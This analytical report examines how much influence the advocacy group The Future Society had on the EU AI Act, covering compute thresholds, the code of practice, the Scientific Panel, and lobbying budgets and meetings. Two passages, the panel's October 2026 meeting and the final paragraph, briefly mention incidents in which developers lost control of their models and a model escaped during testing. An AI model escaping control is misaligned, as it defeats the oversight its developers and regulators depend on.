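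The panel's members recommend a chair and vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission then appoints them. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Moës as vice-chair between June and 5 November 2026, when the Commission last updated the panel's page. Uuk reports that both appeared in those roles before the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November. The Forum had just elected two co-chairs, including Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, part of the group that published the 2025 joint letter on the code. Campaigners who had criticised the Commission's handling of the code now had formal roles advising it.

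Moës's current post at The Future Society is less clear. SCAI listed Moës as executive director in April 2025, two months before applications to the panel opened. An undated Foresight Institute profile gives the same title, and IAPP's *Nick Moës*, also undated, also lists Moës as secretary of the board. The best place to check is the declaration of interests that the Commission publishes for every expert, because experts must update it whenever their circumstances change.

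A post at The Future Society would not disqualify Moës. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, but has no similar ban for advocacy groups. An earlier draft required experts to be free of any conflict of interest, but the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The stricter version would have been hard to apply, since most people who know enough about advanced models to advise on them have worked for someone with a stake in the outcome.

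Experts must declare any other interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their impartiality, including the interests of close relatives. When the Commission assigns a task, it consults the chair and takes possible conflicts into account. Experts serve in a personal capacity, may not take instructions from anyone, and must keep what they learn confidential. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules.

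The panel's voting rules also limit what one member can do. A formal alert to the AI Office about a dangerous model needs a majority, or at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The expert leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members, to ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The vice-chair can do neither alone, but can presumably influence what the panel discusses.

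The panel's work and The Future Society's campaigning now overlap closely. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. In its open letter the next month, The Future Society cited such incidents as a reason for the Commission to use its full powers, including fines. A company facing a fine would have reason to question the impartiality of an adviser with ties to an organisation that had publicly called for fines. The Commission could avoid that dispute by giving the technical work on those cases to other panel members.

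## How much influence did it have?

The Future Society supplied facts and arguments that other people used in the debate over general-purpose AI models. But on the public record, no provision of the AI Act or the code of practice clearly comes from it. In each of the main cases, somebody who had more power or had made an earlier proposal wanted much the same thing.

### What would count as evidence

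An advocacy group can ask for something, see it become law and still have made no difference. Four things would make a connection more convincing:

- The group asked before the text changed.
- The new wording matches its own, ideally in a detail that two people would be unlikely to invent separately.
- A negotiator confirms that the request mattered.
- There is no likelier source, such as a government that already wanted the same thing.

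The evidence comes close to showing that Aleph Alpha's lobbying influenced the German government. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes lobbying papers, obtained by the German group LobbyControl, in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves. Between June and November 2023, the company had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, and the German government took up its argument. In France, the start-up founder Stanislas Polu wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next.

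Even here the last condition is doubtful, because Microsoft and OpenAI had also been telling EU officials to regulate applications instead of the technology.

The test is strict and will miss some real influence. If a group persuades negotiators to keep a clause that others want to delete, the text doesn't change and there is nothing to compare. Private advice is also hard to detect, especially in Parliament, where freedom of information rules don't require members to disclose information about their meetings. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that a group had no influence.

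### What observers say

*Nicolas Miailhe*, a staff biography of the co-founder who ran The Future Society until December 2023, makes the strongest claim. It calls his contributions "instrumental" in establishing governance frameworks and regulatory mechanisms for AI in the EU, the United States and worldwide. Staff biographies exist to present people favourably, so this is weak evidence. When The Future Society endorsed the Act in January 2024, it claimed no credit for any part of it.

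At least one donor, the Future of Life Institute, was satisfied enough to recommend a further grant four months after the deal. But the institute had lobbied on the same law and wanted similar rules, so it was not a neutral judge.

Outside observers mostly treat The Future Society as a source of information. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), a long investigation of lobbying on the Act, cites it twice. One citation is for a list of risks from the most advanced models, including "corporate irresponsibility", meaning that developers warn regulators about their technology while racing to make it more capable. The other is for its estimate that about ten providers would fall into the top tier. *Byte by byte* attributes changes in the law to company lobbyists and national governments. Corporate Europe Observatory exists to expose corporate power, so it had less reason to look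 for the influence of a small non-profit, but it did examine lobbying data and internal documents in some detail.

Academics have used The Future Society's work in a similar way. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites the December memo for the range of compute thresholds under discussion, and Hacker cited its cost estimate the day after the deal. Shortly before the final trilogue, Stanford CRFM mapped the opposing camps and named the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and the Future of Life Institute among the civil society groups that wanted requirements for foundation models. It did not include The Future Society, although the organization's blueprint had come out two months earlier.

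The Future of Life Institute has received much more attention than The Future Society. Summarising a Politico story, NEWS.am reported that the institute had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act, at times against Google and Microsoft, and that most people agreed it had been effective in Brussels. The institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) goes further, saying that it became one of the most significant players in AI policy in Europe, the United States and internationally. That is self-praise, but journalists had reported something similar. Comparable press coverage of The Future Society is hard to find.

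Negotiators have said little about individual groups. In Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (2023), a lawmaker described nine months of consultation with large and small technology companies, civil society and academia, and said, as most politicians would, that no single lobby had dictated decisions.

### The compute threshold had many parents

The blueprint of 27 September 2023 narrowly meets the first condition. On 17 October, the press reported that negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models". Microsoft knew by 13 October, when it argued in a position paper, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from a member state, that the rules should cover only the most capable models. Negotiators were probably already discussing the idea when the blueprint came out, though they could have taken it from the blueprint in the two weeks that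 followed.

The negotiators also had Parliament's earlier work to build on. In March 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators had proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. By June, Parliament had replaced this with what Corporate Europe Observatory calls a "tier-based approach". General-purpose AI was not automatically high-risk, but foundation models had a list of duties and generative ones had extra duties. There was no separate level for the most capable foundation models. The blueprint publicly proposed such a level before the negotiators' version became known, which is the best argument for The Future Society's influence on the tiers. According to Stanford CRFM, Hacker had proposed a three-layer scheme even earlier.

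The wording does not help show how much influence The Future Society had, because the negotiators used different terms. The Future Society wrote of "Type-II" and "cutting-edge" models, while the negotiators wrote of "very capable" models and later of "systemic risk".

Another group concerned with extreme risks made a very similar proposal that autumn. *AI Act Trilogue* (Bas, 2023), a position paper for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, proposed stricter duties for a class of "frontier models" starting at 10^24 FLOP, a level that seven existing models exceeded. The paper opened with paragraphs that negotiators could copy into the law. It also explained that the threshold would need to be lowered as better algorithms made dangerous abilities available with less compute, and raised as regulators gradually learned which existing models they could stop worrying about.

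This was about two months before The Future Society published the same figure. If the negotiators had chosen 10^24, the text would not have shown which organisation had persuaded them. Bas also points out that Parliament's June text already required the future AI Office to issue guidelines on when training a foundation model counts as a "large training run". Compute thresholds were therefore in a negotiating text three months before the blueprint, though with no number or stricter duties attached.

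The Spanish presidency is a more likely source than either group because it drafted the compromises. Stanford CRFM's proposal of 1 December is a less likely source, since the presidency had circulated its own text three days earlier and the Stanford researchers described their two tiers as "in line with Spain". Negotiators also didn't follow the proposal on its main difference from the presidency's text. The researchers wanted the AI Office to set the threshold by a model's impact on society, measured by things like the number of paying customers, applications built on it or queries it receives. Negotiators made compute the main test and kept user numbers as one of several criteria for designating a model.

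| Date in 2023 | Proposal | What would put a model in the strictest class |
|---|---|---|
| June | Parliament | No such class, but guidelines on "large training runs" |
| 27 September | The Future Society, blueprint | Generality, with compute as a stand-in |
| October | Bas | 10^24 FLOP at first, supplemented by other benchmarks |
| 28 November | Spanish presidency | 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users |
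| 1 December | Stanford CRFM | Impact on society, with a threshold set by the AI Office |
| December | The Future Society, memo | 10^24 FLOP |
| 8 December | Final deal | 10^25 FLOP, or designation on other criteria |

In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer attributes the deal almost entirely to the EU institutions. The Commission and the Spanish presidency guided it, Parliament supplied much of the substance, and the Council supplied the structure. A provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. The main feature Kutterer traces to a non-profit is the use of compute, credited to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

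The Future Society may have helped bring about the final change, which lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Shortly before the last trilogue, it pointed out in a memo that 10^26 would cover no existing model. But Parliament's negotiators wanted stricter rules anyway, and anyone could have seen the problem with 10^26 from public estimates of training compute. Without a negotiator's account of that night, the memo's influence remains a good guess.

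### The AI Office and the Scientific Panel

There is better evidence that The Future Society's ideas reached another organisation. Bas argues that an AI Office with its own legal personality would be more effective than a committee that merely coordinates national authorities, and cites a 2023 work by Moës and colleagues in support. So at least one member of The Future Society's staff had made the case for such an office by October, and another advocacy group had taken it to the negotiators.

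The influence on the Act is much less clear. Parliament's lead negotiators also wanted an independent office, and a citation that gives only the year doesn't establish who argued for it first. Negotiators eventually dropped the independence that Moës and colleagues had defended and made the Office part of the Commission.

There is even less evidence that The Future Society influenced the creation of the Scientific Panel. It welcomed the panel in January 2024, after the deal, but an earlier request for such a panel is hard to find. Moës has been the panel's vice-chair since 2026, which may give The Future Society's ideas more weight in future but doesn't show who proposed the panel.

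### The safety chapter of the code

In 2025 The Future Society again made its requests before the text changed, and the final code met some of the joint letter's demands. But it was only one of sixteen signatories, and the Act's negotiators wrote a separate letter on the same subject. Because the negotiators could explain what Parliament and the Council had meant, their letter is more likely to have influenced the drafters, if any letter did.

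In 2023 Bas, again citing Moës and colleagues, suggested that the Act should require providers of frontier models to set up a compliance function, with specific people responsible for following the rules. The final code similarly requires providers to divide up responsibility for risk. But Bas took the idea from the Digital Services Act, and the drafters could easily have done the same.

The Future Society may have done more to prevent changes than to cause them. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Meyer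 (2025) found that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act worried the EU might weaken its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration.

Outside evaluation stayed in the final code despite that pressure, and The Future Society was among the groups that pushed for it. It is very hard to tell how much its advocacy mattered, because there were so many participants and the chairs had a duty of confidentiality.

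### What it did not get

The Future Society's failures are easier to establish than its successes. The compute threshold was ten times what it had asked for, the final duties were lighter than those in Article 28b, and the code met only some of the demands the organization had signed or published.

The removal of independent experts from Article 28b is a useful comparison because others had asked for it in writing. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft's papers for national governments during the trilogue sought to remove "references to independent experts". In August 2023 the US government proposed a milder change, under which experts would need to be only "sufficiently" independent. The reference was gone by late November. These requests match the change more closely in timing and wording than anything The Future Society can point to, but because the two were similar, it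 is impossible to say which one succeeded.

European developers were content with the result. Arthur Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, and Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, spoke of significant improvements "on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory called the outcome a major victory for the largest technology companies, partly because only GPT-4 then exceeded the compute threshold. That judgement is a little too sweeping, because many more models have exceeded the threshold as models have grown. But it suggests that The Future Society lost the argument over where to set the threshold.

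### Fifty times the money

The technology industry's declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. In 2023 The Future Society declared a budget of just under €2 million for all its work worldwide, less than a fiftieth of what the industry spent on lobbying the EU. Industry spending has since reached €151 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, and Energy Daily puts the increase since 2021 at 55%. Meta accounts for over €10 million of the annual total, about five times The Future Society's entire 2023 budget.

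Industry also had far more meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory counted these in 2023, before the final deal:

| | Meetings on AI | With industry and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament | 277 | 185 (67%) | About one in ten |
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

Google had ten of the Commission meetings, nearly as many as all civil society organisations together. The Future Society had three in all of 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory later put the corporate share of that year's high-level Commission meetings at 78%, lower than in its earlier count.

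Resources also affect how much detail a lobbyist can offer. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the same four-column layout the negotiators were using. The first three columns gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. The fourth, which the negotiators used for the agreed text, gave Meta's own wording and its reasons. An organisation with the equivalent of two people on EU work can do this for a few articles but not for a whole law.

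The Future Society's budget probably limited it less than its lack of political leverage did. Mistral had only 22 employees and was a few months old when it helped change the French government's position, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister, and it gave the government a national champion to defend. The Future Society had no company for a government to protect and, as far as anyone has shown, no government willing to block the Act on its behalf.

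### Whether such groups crowd out rights groups

One complaint critics make about organisations that focus on catastrophic risk is that their donors' money draws attention away from harms AI already causes. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies how automated decisions affect people, argues in its *Position Paper* that ideas such as superintelligence receive outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance. The group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making them the only focus. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that talk of existential risk helped the largest companies, which could gain access to political leaders and offer voluntary promises about the distant future.

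Others worry about the regulator itself. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. This movement tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has devoted much attention to threats to humanity's future. Bertuzzi contrasts the movement's influence with that of an AI ethics tradition based on human rights. Officials' links could affect which risks seem most urgent to them when staff are scarce, though they don't determine how officials will apply the law.

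The complaint about donors partly applies to The Future Society, which received about 18% of its declared 2023 budget from the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks. But The Future Society asked for binding duties on models that already existed, explicitly rejected self-regulation, and signed the 2025 letter on discrimination and child abuse material. It was on the same side as the rights groups in that dispute.

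Rights groups also have money of their own. The European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024* reports that the fund raised more than €5 million in new funding that year. Its *Annual report 2025* says that a year later it supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries with the help of 17 funders. This makes it less likely that groups like The Future Society are taking funding from rights groups. But divided equally among 60 organisations, €5 million comes to about €83,000 each, while The Future Society alone took in $3.4 million in 2024. A group with one large budget can keep specialists on a technical file for years, which many small groups cannot do.

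Rights groups tend to blame someone other than The Future Society for what has gone wrong with the Act. *One year of the AI Act*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, criticises delays, poor consultation of affected communities and the undue influence of industry lobbies. The meeting figures support this view. If rights groups lacked time with officials in 2023, the 84 meetings with industry were a much bigger reason than the few with The Future Society.

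The final code is better evidence for the critics, because fundamental rights are not among the four risks that every provider in the strict class must assess. The code therefore protects people better against the risks that safety groups care most about. This doesn't mean that those groups caused the omission, since the companies' own frameworks also left out fundamental rights.

### Who gains from rules for the largest models

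Another criticism is that concentrating on the most capable models benefits technical experts and the companies that build the models. Microsoft's lobbying lends this some support. As soon as the new tier was under discussion, the company argued for regulating only the top category. That narrow scope suited Microsoft, a large company with many smaller models.

The Future Society's blueprint had duties for every tier, with the most for the largest developers. Google, which would have been in the top tier, asked negotiators to reject that tier. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Kutterer argues that the final rules burden a few companies but benefit every firm that builds on their models, by giving it information it could not otherwise obtain.

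The point about experts is harder to dismiss. Rules that require model evaluations create work for people who evaluate models, and Miailhe now runs a business that does this. *Nicolas Miailhe* describes PRISM Eval, a Paris start-up that Miailhe co-founded, as a specialist in evaluating the most advanced models. Miailhe led The Future Society until the month it published a memo in which it estimated the cost of outside evaluation and concluded that it was affordable. There is no sign that this interest affected the organisation's position, which many groups without such a link shared. But if the company was already planned by then, readers of the memo might have wanted to know about it.

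Technical rules also favour organisations that can afford technical staff. A participant in work on AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the process takes hours every week and some money, and that most non-profits have neither. The Future Society was unusual among non-profits in having someone on the standards committees, where Moës represented Belgium, but large companies can send whole teams and hire consultants who do not have to name their clients. Oleart and Flores Moleón also warn of several risks, including regulatory capture and the EU approach's reliance on private infrastructure.

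### Whether they pushed the Act beyond regulating uses

Companies such as Microsoft and Aleph Alpha made almost the opposite complaint. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI, and that rules for the models themselves departed from its original logic. On this view, groups worried about extreme risks turned a product safety law into a law about a technology.

The Future Society did not bring about these rules alone. Parliament was debating general-purpose AI in the summer of 2022, and by that December national governments had agreed in principle that its providers should have some duties, both well before the blueprint appeared. Press reports suggest the Future of Life Institute may deserve some credit or blame for those early changes, but The Future Society's public requests came too late to affect them.

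Kutterer also disputes that the Act changed its logic. The Commission's 2021 proposal already expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them, so a duty to provide documentation is a natural extension. Adding systemic risks, which by nature are not confined to one use, gave the Act another category of risk, and Kutterer sees this as a broader application of the risk-based approach.

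This is convincing for the basic duties. For the strict class, it is partly a matter of definition, because the Act now has a category that applies however the model is used, which the Commission did not propose in 2021. More importantly, rules about uses could not have dealt with a model that escapes during a test, before it has any users. The incidents of 2026 have made the industry's position harder to defend than it was in 2023.
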